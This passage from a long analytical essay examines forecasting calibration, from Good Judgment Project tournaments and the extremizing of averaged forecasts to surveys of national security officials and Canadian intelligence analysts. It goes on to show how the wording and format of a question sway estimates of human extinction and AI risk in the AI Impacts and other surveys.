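| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mostly by making people less confident. Working in teams mostly made them more accurate. The benefit of an hour's training lasted all year, even though calibration training in the laboratory had transferred poorly between tasks.

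Even the people who worked alone without training were only about 4 points overconfident, and the researchers don't know why. Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one, and the group was well calibrated from the start, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that they learned from seeing their scores. The volunteers could also skip questions, and the scoring encouraged them to answer only when they thought they could beat the others. Experts are less free to skip a question when a journalist or a minister asks for their opinion.

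The average error was small, but errors were larger for forecasts made with near certainty. Moore and colleagues found that forecasts made with 95 percent confidence were right 90 percent of the time, and forecasts made with 100 percent confidence only 84 percent of the time. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman reads the calibration curves that Mellers and colleagues published for the first two years as showing that events given a 95 percent chance happened closer to 85 percent of the time. These figures mean that people who said 95 percent were wrong two or three times as often as they should have been.

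Forecasters expressed complete certainty in nearly 8 percent of all forecasts. When they did so in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update. Updating would have helped, but someone who is certain in the first weeks of a question that stays open for months is usually already overconfident.

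### What made superforecasters different

After the first year, the project named the 60 best performers, about the top 2 percent, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. The table shows average Brier scores from the second year for questions open for at least a month. These scores are on Brier's original scale, so they are twice what they would be on the modern scale.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
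|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in its last week. They were better calibrated than the trained teams, but much of their advantage came from higher resolution, meaning they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. They were still slightly overconfident, with a calibration curve just below the diagonal.

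They also worked much harder. A superforecaster made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

If the 60 superforecasters' first-year success had been luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their scores stayed high for two years in a row. This is good evidence of skill, but the project moved all 60 into elite teams, so we can't tell how well they would have done without each other's help.

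The project needed a year of scored questions to identify these forecasters. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock argue in a 2025 paper, listed in *Tetlock CV Oct 2025*, that full accuracy scoring finds skilled forecasters faster. Friedman's study from the same year found national security officials significantly more overconfident than the project's ordinary volunteers, which suggests that those volunteers were already unusual.

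### Why averages are often too cautious

The Good Judgment Project combined its volunteers' forecasts into a single probability for each question. Its best method gave some forecasters more weight, discounted old forecasts, and then moved the result further from 50 percent, a step called extremizing. Extremizing can make sense even when the individual forecasters are overconfident, because the average of their forecasts can still be too close to 50 percent.

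Suppose three analysts are judging whether a fugitive is in a house. Before seeing any evidence, they would all have said 50 percent. One knows that his courier visits the house, another has a photograph of a man who looks like him, and the third has a recording of a voice like his. Each clue is three times as probable if he is there as if he isn't, and the clues are independent. So each analyst puts the odds at 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

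Suppose three analysts start at even odds, and each sees an independent clue that triples the odds. Each is right to say 75 percent, so their average is also 75 percent. But someone who had all three clues would triple the odds three times and reach 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. The average is too low because it reflects the evidence of only one clue.

Extremizing multiplies the log odds of the average by some factor. Here, a factor of 3 turns 75 percent into 96 percent, which is the correct answer. The next table shows three other situations in which the same factor gives the wrong answer.

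| Situation | Average | After extremizing | Warranted by all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate clues | 75% | 96% | 96% |
| All three saw the same clue | 75% | 96% | 75% |
| Three separate clues, but each analyst exaggerates and says 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Three separate clues, starting from 1%, each raising it to 5% | 5% | 0.015% | 59% |

When all three analysts have seen the same clue, they have no separate evidence to combine, so extremizing their average makes it overconfident. When each analyst overstates the strength of her own clue, their average of 90 percent is still below the 96 percent that the combined evidence supports, so it should still be extremized, but by less.

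The last row matters most for unlikely events. Each analyst has found a clue that makes the event about five times as likely as it seemed before, so their combined evidence should make them far more worried than any one of them is alone. But extremizing pushes their average towards zero because it is below 50 percent. The correction should start from the 1 percent probability they had before they saw their evidence.

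In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) describe methods for extremizing a group's forecast, often starting from the base rate. They add that simple averaging is enough if people have roughly the same information and differ mainly because of random errors. So before extremizing, we need to know why the group's members disagree, which is often hard to find out.

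Officials faced a case like the fugitive example before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. They gave probabilities from about 35 to 95 percent that he was there, with a median of about 75, according to a talk on Edge (2015). In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock advises moving such a figure further from 50 percent the more diverse the forecasters' viewpoints are. The officials had presumably seen much of the same intelligence, which would justify only a small adjustment. Bin Laden was there, but that one outcome is only weak evidence that 95 percent was a better estimate than 75.

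### Looking further ahead

Most of the evidence from tournaments concerns the near future. The 344 questions that Moore and colleagues analysed were open for 114 days on average, and the longest for about a year and a half. Most forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 study were for one, three or five years ahead. Accuracy fell for both specialists and non-specialists as the events became more distant, though how fast it fell depended on the subject.

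Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts that nobody could fully score until 2022. In 1988 and 1997 they estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, because nuclear status and borders change slowly and the changes often have visible causes.

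On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 over the three time spans, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters (on the usual scale from 0 to 1). The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but the specialists did so by less. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups tended to underestimate the probability of border changes.

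So some forecasts 25 years ahead contain real information, and expertise sometimes helps. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear results depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. To test how fragile the results were, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

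### Events that hardly ever happen

Tournaments provide little evidence about how well people estimate very small probabilities, partly because IARPA avoided questions about very unlikely events. It wanted difficult questions, and considered events with a chance below 10 percent or above 90 percent too easy to predict. Questions between those limits are sensible for comparing forecasters, but they don't test whether someone can tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk.

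Adding questions about rare events would help only up to a point, because checking very small probabilities takes many cases. If all 344 questions had been about independent events, each with a one in 1,000 chance of happening, there would have been a 71 percent chance that none of them happened.

Coarse answer scales can also hide small risks. In the long-range study, people could choose only multiples of 10 percent, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of the answers were zero. Someone who believed that a country had a 4 percent chance of going nuclear in the next five years would have given the same answer as someone who thought it impossible.

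Small risks also add up over time in a way that people tend to underestimate. If the chance of an event is f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 4 percent chance every five years comes to 18 percent over 25 years, and a 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war comes to 63 percent over a century. A person who used the annual estimate for the whole century would give 1 percent, and one who added up the annual chances would give 100 percent.

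Starting from the base rate, as forecasters are usually advised to do, can lead to poor scores when something unusual happens. On 1 September 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 (lower is better), about the same as if they had said 15 percent throughout, and did worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

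One such miss doesn't make 15 percent a bad forecast, and the trained teams' habits improved their accuracy over a year of questions. For an event with no precedent, forecasters have no base rate to start from and no series of similar questions to show whether good habits help.

Superforecasters have since estimated the chance of human extinction, but they earned their reputation on questions that usually resolved within months. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that calibration training seems to carry over only modestly between subjects.

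## The 2025 study of nearly 2,000 national security officials

Military officers and diplomats, unlike the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, often have to make quick judgments on subjects they didn't choose. Between 2015 and 2023, Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 such officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He published the results in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

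The officials were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes more than 90 percent of students took part, so the sample isn't limited to people who enjoy forecasting.

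Each official gave probabilities for 30 to 40 statements, which produced 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about facts that Friedman could check immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 judgments were forecasts, such as the probability that Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

### How often the officials were right

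The table shows how many statements were true at four levels of stated probability. The last column gives the average Brier score of the answers at each level, calculated from the other two columns. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Statements that were true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.35 |
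| 95% | 62% | 0.34 |

When officials judged something 90 percent likely, or odds of 9 to 1, they were right only about 1.3 times for every time they were wrong. About one numerical answer in seven was 0 or 100 percent, and more than a quarter of those were wrong.

The average official had a Brier score of 0.280. Among the 1,470 whose individual scores Friedman reports, 68 percent would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question. Sixteen percent scored worse than they would have, on average, by choosing probabilities at random.

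The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated at 90 percent were true much more often than those they rated at 10 percent. But their overconfidence lowered their scores more than this knowledge raised them. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment.

All 19 classes were overconfident. Men and women did about equally badly, as did officers and civilians. Participants were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments about facts, but the forecasting questions may have been harder.

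Friedman also had results from 775 members of the public, recruited online, who had taken the same survey as one War College class. Of the statements they called 95 percent likely to be true, 55 percent were true, compared with 62 percent for the officials across all the surveys. Careers in national security evidently did little to prevent overconfidence on these questions. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman says he has found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

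### The pull of the statement in the question

The errors were larger for statements the officials thought likely. Statements they rated at 90 percent were true 57 percent of the time, a gap of 33 points, while those they rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points. This difference could be an artifact of the survey, because high estimates look less accurate and low ones more accurate when most of the statements are false.

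Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and randomly assigned officials to one or the other. For example, half might be asked for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two statements can't both be true, so the two groups' average answers should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible.

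The two estimates in each pair added up to 110 percent on average, and the total was above 100 for 244 of the 280 questions. The share of true statements can't explain this, because at most one statement in each pair is true. Random errors can't easily explain it either, because they would push high answers down about as much as they pushed low answers up, and the total would stay near 100.

People therefore seem to give a statement a higher probability when asked about it than when asked about its opposite. Friedman suggests this is because people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and because they tend to agree with statements in surveys.

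The pull is modest, about 5 points for each version, but a rough calculation suggests that it could account for nearly all of the difference in overconfidence between high and low probabilities. If every answer was 5 points too high, the officials' 90s should have been 85s and their 10s should have been 5s. Compared with the actual hit rates of 57 and 32 percent, those answers would be off by 28 and 27 points, instead of 33 and 22. Most of the overconfidence would remain, about equally in both directions.

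One remedy is to ask about several possibilities at once. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts may have been more prone to this mistake because their work was organised around the chance that Iraq was building nuclear weapons. Asking how likely the tubes were to be for centrifuges, rockets or something else would have given the other explanations the same prominence.

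Some evidence suggests that analysts resist this tendency when they consider several explanations. In a technique called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, analysts compare each piece of evidence with every explanation on a list. According to *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, British analysts in experiments on this technique showed little sign of favouring evidence for one preferred explanation.

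### Answers in words

Officials rarely use percentages at work, so the unfamiliar format might have distorted their judgments. In four rounds of the survey, Friedman had a random subset of officials answer instead with the seven terms then recommended to US intelligence analysts, from "remote" to "almost certainly".

When the officials called a statement almost certain, it was true 68 percent of the time. Judging by the answers in Kucharski's quiz, that is much too low for any common reading of the phrase.

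Statements that officials said had a "remote chance" of being true were true 12 percent of the time, while those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Friedman concludes that using words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference, but that conclusion fits the top of the scale better than the bottom. The officials may have saved "remote" for statements they felt surer were false. Some of the difference could also come from the questions, because the numerical answers include rounds in which nobody answered in words.

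### The two-minute briefing

Friedman also tested whether a warning would help. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and saw a calibration curve showing this. They also read that almost all of those participants would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty. Reading the warning took two minutes on average. Another 643 officials took the survey without the warning.

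Officials who read the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. Their probabilities were on average 23 percentage points from 50 percent, versus 28 for the other group. In Friedman's analysis, this greater caution accounts for 91 percent of the improvement.

A gain from two minutes of reading is impressive, but 0.274 is still worse than answering 50 percent to every question. The officials took the survey only once, immediately after the briefing, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. For that half hour, they may just have been following a professor's instruction to write smaller numbers.

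### How much a quick survey can show

Friedman acknowledges the study's main weakness, which is that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. He presents the results as a measure of their intuitions. He argues that intuitions matter anyway, because first impressions influence later analysis and because commanders often have no time for anything else. He adds that senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on an intuitive assumption that the US military could easily stabilise the country.

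The choice of questions is a more serious problem, as it was for the laboratory quizzes. Friedman didn't draw them at random from the judgments officials make at work. The public also did poorly on the same survey, which is consistent with questions that mislead almost everyone. The large number of judgments doesn't remove this problem, because they come from only about 250 questions, and one misleading question can produce hundreds of errors. Friedman got similar results from almost any subset of the questions, so a few bad ones can't be responsible. But the whole set could still be harder than the questions officials usually face.

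The study also tested individuals, while governments usually rely on judgments that several people have discussed. Discussion can expose mistakes, but it can also make like-minded people's views more extreme.

### The Canadian forecasts

Forecasts that analysts made on the job look very different. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In their internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts numbers from 0 to 10. For example, one judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two outside experts later worked out what had happened.

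Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The average Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for uncertainty plus 0.016 for calibration error minus 0.182 for resolution. The calibration error was mostly underconfidence, as the stated probabilities were on average about 8 points too close to 50 percent.

Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this by making the forecasts more extreme. They multiplied the log odds by 2.2 and rounded to the nearest number the analysts used, so that 7.5 out of 10 became 9 and 9 became 10. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the forecasts were right fell from 12.7 to 4.6 points. The rounding goes too far at the top, since 10 out of 10 means that an error is impossible, but 9 out of 10 was clearly too cautious.

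Friedman recommends the opposite correction. He advises officials to treat something they think likely as closer to 60 percent than 90, and something they think unlikely as closer to 40 percent than 10. Changing every Canadian forecast to 60 or 40 percent would have raised the average Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.17.

### What could explain the difference

The Canadian forecasts may have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 96 percent of them covered less than a year and over half received a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01. Predicting that two countries won't go to war in the next six months, for example, is usually safe. The best teams in the Good Judgment Project achieved similar scores over similar periods.

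Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions were the main reason for the underconfidence, because the underconfidence was greater on forecasts that experts rated as harder. The hard-easy effect would produce the opposite pattern. But the experts rated difficulty after the events, when a surprising outcome looks harder to predict than an unsurprising one. Tetlock and Mellers add that even the "harder" forecasts may have been easy compared with those in other studies.

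The analysts also had some control over what they forecast and how precisely. About 16 percent of their forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number, and the outcomes of about 20 percent of the rest were too ambiguous to score. Vague language is tempting when a question is hard, so the scored forecasts may have been the easier ones. When Mandel and Barnes counted each forecast without a number as 50 percent, the average Brier score rose only to 0.097. But a 50 percent forecast can't score worse than 0.25, so this doesn't show how the analysts would have done if they had been required to give a number every time.

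Another possible reason is that the analysts had to defend their forecasts. A manager reviewed each one, often after the analyst had consulted other experts, and a mistake could embarrass the whole unit. Underconfidence was greater on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers, as we would expect if fear of a serious mistake made the analysts cautious. But they gave few probabilities between 40 and 60 percent, so they weren't simply hedging. Friedman suggests that an organisation may correct, and even overcorrect, its members' natural overconfidence.

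A later experiment makes it less likely that review and accountability are the whole explanation. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts true-or-false statements about which of two large cities had more people. No manager checked their answers. The analysts were underconfident, though the researchers had expected overconfidence. This may be because the questions were easy for them, as they got 80 percent right on the first test, or because they brought a professional habit of caution into the experiment.

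But the same analysts were badly overconfident when they gave ranges for city populations, even though they were underconfident on another task about the same subject. Averaged over tests before and after a training course, their 90 percent ranges contained the truth only about 56 percent of the time. Analysts often judge whether a claim is true, but they may have less practice at giving ranges.

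Differences in the questions and in how people worked on them could therefore explain why Friedman's results differ from the Canadian ones. We can't tell how much each contributed, because neither study had the same people answer the same questions both quickly and after a careful review. Friedman summarises studies of real American intelligence judgments, and their results are also mixed. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts and found that they were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

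This uncertainty makes general warnings against overconfidence risky. The course that Kelly and Mandel tested lasted three to four hours and taught people, among other things, to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. It made the analysts' ranges much better calibrated, but it also lowered their confidence on the true-or-false questions, where they were already too cautious. Friedman's briefing also worked mainly by making people less certain, so it might have made the Canadian forecasts worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* makes a similar argument about the warnings intelligence agencies already give their staff. An agency would need to know which way its analysts err before correcting them. But Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies don't track how accurate their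 forecasts are.

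## How the form of the question changes estimates of human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked people from the same sample for odds instead of a percentage, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up gave people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

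| Median answer | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate of extinction is 750,000 times the second, and for AI the factor is 600,000. In log odds, the median estimate of extinction moved from −2.9 to −16.5, a bigger change than going from 50 to 99.99 percent.

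Few people can have believed both numbers, so at least one must be a poor measure of what they thought. Many may have had no definite belief before the survey and chosen a number that seemed to suit the question.

The second answer, 1 in 15 million, is a strange estimate too. If the risk stayed that low, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, several times longer than mammals have existed. The participants probably hadn't worked that out, so their answer is weak evidence that the public considers extinction practically impossible.

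### Two changes at once

The follow-up changed the format and also added examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The format could matter because people see percentages and odds in different settings. Percentages usually describe things like rain or elections, where most of the numbers lie between 5 and 95. "One in a million" makes people think of lotteries. A 0.1 percent chance may therefore sound tiny while a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds worrying, though they are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might write 1 percent in a survey that asks for percentages and 1 in 10 million in one that asks for odds.

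The examples could affect estimates through anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. People who see a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million may think answers of that size are normal. If the rarest example had been the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, about 1 in 100, the median estimate might have been much higher. But people can also learn from the examples. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning learns from the list that her answer should be below 1 in 300,000.

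Separating the effect of asking for odds from the effect of showing examples would take four groups: two giving percentages and two giving odds, with one group in each pair seeing examples first. The percentage group would see the same examples written as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning). The Institute's surveys compared only percentages without examples and odds with examples. Together, the two changes had an enormous effect, which is enough to make the public's 5 percent very weak evidence of what people believe.

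We also don't know how experts would have answered the version that asks for odds. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Asking for odds would probably have a smaller effect on both groups, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would be important. If asking for odds lowered the experts' median by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, it would fall from 3 percent to about 1 in 33,000.

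### Ones, fives and fifties

People who answer in percent tend to use whole numbers, so their lowest answer above zero is 1 percent. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance must then write either 0, which sounds like a claim that it can't happen, or 1, which is a hundred times too high. For people who round to multiples of five, as many did in Kucharski's quiz, the lowest answer above zero is 5 percent, which was also the public's median for extinction.

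Rounding can also make estimates too low, as when people in Tetlock's long-range study rounded small chances down to zero. People who are unwilling to write zero round small risks up instead, which exaggerates them.

Some experts do give estimates below 1 percent when they answer in percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on a panel of AI experts gave a 0.08 percent chance that, if AI progressed slowly, it would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. That experts on the panel were willing to go below 1 percent is some reason to expect less distortion among experts than among the public.

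Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people who answer "50 percent" often mean "fifty-fifty" in the loose sense of having no idea. Suppose 90 people put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and ten others write 50 because they don't know. The average is 5.9 percent, though nobody gave an answer near that. The median is still 1 percent, so it is the better summary when a few people use 50 this way. But the median doesn't correct for a habit that most people share, such as rounding a tiny chance up to 1 percent.

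Polls that offer words instead of numbers can make the public seem far more worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. If "somewhat likely" meant roughly what "likely" usually means, about half the country would expect AI to destroy humanity. The college graduates had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at either 2 percent or 1 in 30 million. The surveys covered different people at different times, and only the graduates' survey set a deadline, but much of the difference may come from people using "somewhat likely" to mean that the danger should be taken seriously.

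### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures from AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so the newest answers are almost two years old.

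In the main question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figures for the latest survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
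| Response rate | 15% | 10% |

Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers' December 2024 answers were at or below 1 percent and a quarter were at or above 25 percent, with some as high as 100 percent.

The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about 2 percentage points. Rounding may explain why. If many people answer 5 or 10 percent and few answer anything in between, the median jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half answer at least 10. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to such outcomes, depending on the wording. In the latest survey, the figure was 51 percent for all the wordings combined. Researchers seem to have become more worried, but the doubled median doesn't show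 that they think the risk has doubled.

AI Impacts randomly gives each participant one of three versions of the question. The first is general, the second is limited to the next hundred years, and the third is about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. In 2023 the median estimate was 5 percent for the first two and 10 percent for the third.

These answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI and can't be more probable than the whole category. Mentioning a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Friedman suggested a similar explanation for why officials gave higher probabilities to whichever statement he asked about.

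In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts describes the finding of at least 5 percent as robust across the different versions of the question. This is fair with respect to wording, since the medians differ only by a factor of two. But every version asked for a percentage, so if that format pushes answers upwards, it would do so in all of them. AI Impacts itself lists the objection that people who say 5 percent might mean something closer to 0.01 percent, or even less. Asking some of the researchers for odds instead would test this directly.

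Asking about worries instead of probabilities gives yet another impression. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can see a 10 percent chance of disaster and still think first of misinformation or job losses.

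*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the survey's main question. Their overall answer matches the researchers' latest median, but according to the paper, the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published expert polls. Their answers therefore should not count as further support for 10 percent.

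### Who answers the surveys

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey did not reply. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate how worried researchers are overall.

AI Impacts makes a good case that this effect is small. Its invitation for the 2023 survey described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to take part, which should attract some without strong views. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the word "extinction". Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped an extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5 percent.

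A 15 percent response rate is also not unusual for a survey this large. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10 percent.

Women responded to the survey at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list.

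The most persuasive evidence comes from researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are very unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction, but their median estimate was also 5 percent.

Researchers who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as the whole group, 5 percent. We would expect this if people simply choose 5 percent for something that seems unlikely but can't be dismissed. The survey may therefore represent the views of AI researchers fairly well, even though those views may not contain much information about the risk.

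None of these checks can measure the views of people who never opened the invitation. If most of them would have said 1 percent, the median for the whole field would be near 1 percent. But they didn't know the survey would ask about extinction, so it is hard to see why their views would differ so much from those of the people who replied.

### Two nearly identical questions, decades apart

AI Impacts also asks, in two ways, when AI will be able to do everything people can do. One wording uses "high-level machine intelligence," which means that unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other uses "full automation of labor," which means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

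An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. But in each of the last three surveys, the researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation decades after they could do every task. The table shows the years by which they gave each milestone a 50 percent chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the older dates for full automation.

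| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is shrinking, but it is still several decades long. When AI Impacts announced the results of the 2023 survey, it said the two questions had received very different answers "as always", and the paper on the latest survey still describes the reason as unclear.

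One possibility is that people read the second question as asking when machines will actually replace workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reads it that way, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition requires only that the machines could be built. If specialists writing about the survey read the question this way, some of the participants probably did too.

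Another possibility is that "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of jobs such as nurse, judge and plumber, and how hard each would be to automate. If so, researchers work out a date from whatever the question brings to mind rather than report one they already had, and they may estimate the chance of extinction the same way.

### Seven boxes at Harvard

Nate Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke about it at Harvard in March 2026, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by Kestin and Soares, compares what 89 audience members thought before and after the event.

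They used the main AI Impacts question with two changes. They asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, and instead of writing a number, people chose one of seven ranges:

- under 5 percent (very unlikely or impossible)
- 5–20 percent (unlikely)
- 20–40 percent (possible but unlikely)
- 40–60 percent (roughly a coin flip)
- 60–80 percent (more likely than not)
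- 80–95 percent (very likely)
- above 95 percent (near certain)

Before the talk, the median answer was 40–60 percent, the middle option on the list. We would expect people who had no idea to choose that option, and respondents rated their confidence at only 2.7 out of 5 on average. Only one of the seven options was below 5 percent, so someone who believed the probability was 4 percent would have chosen the same option as someone who believed it was 1 in 15 million. The same audience might have given a very different median if the options had ranged from "under 1 in a million" to "over 10 percent."

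The ranges can't be the whole reason for the high estimates. People who go to an evening talk with that title are probably more worried than most, and a catastrophe is more likely under the assumption that nobody restrains the companies. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems.

After about an hour of talk, debate and questions, the median rose to the 60–80 percent range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Politeness towards the speaker may explain some of the increase, although the survey was anonymous. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers after hearing one advocate and a moderator who raised objections.

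### What counts as a catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. For each risk in their area of expertise, participants divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030.

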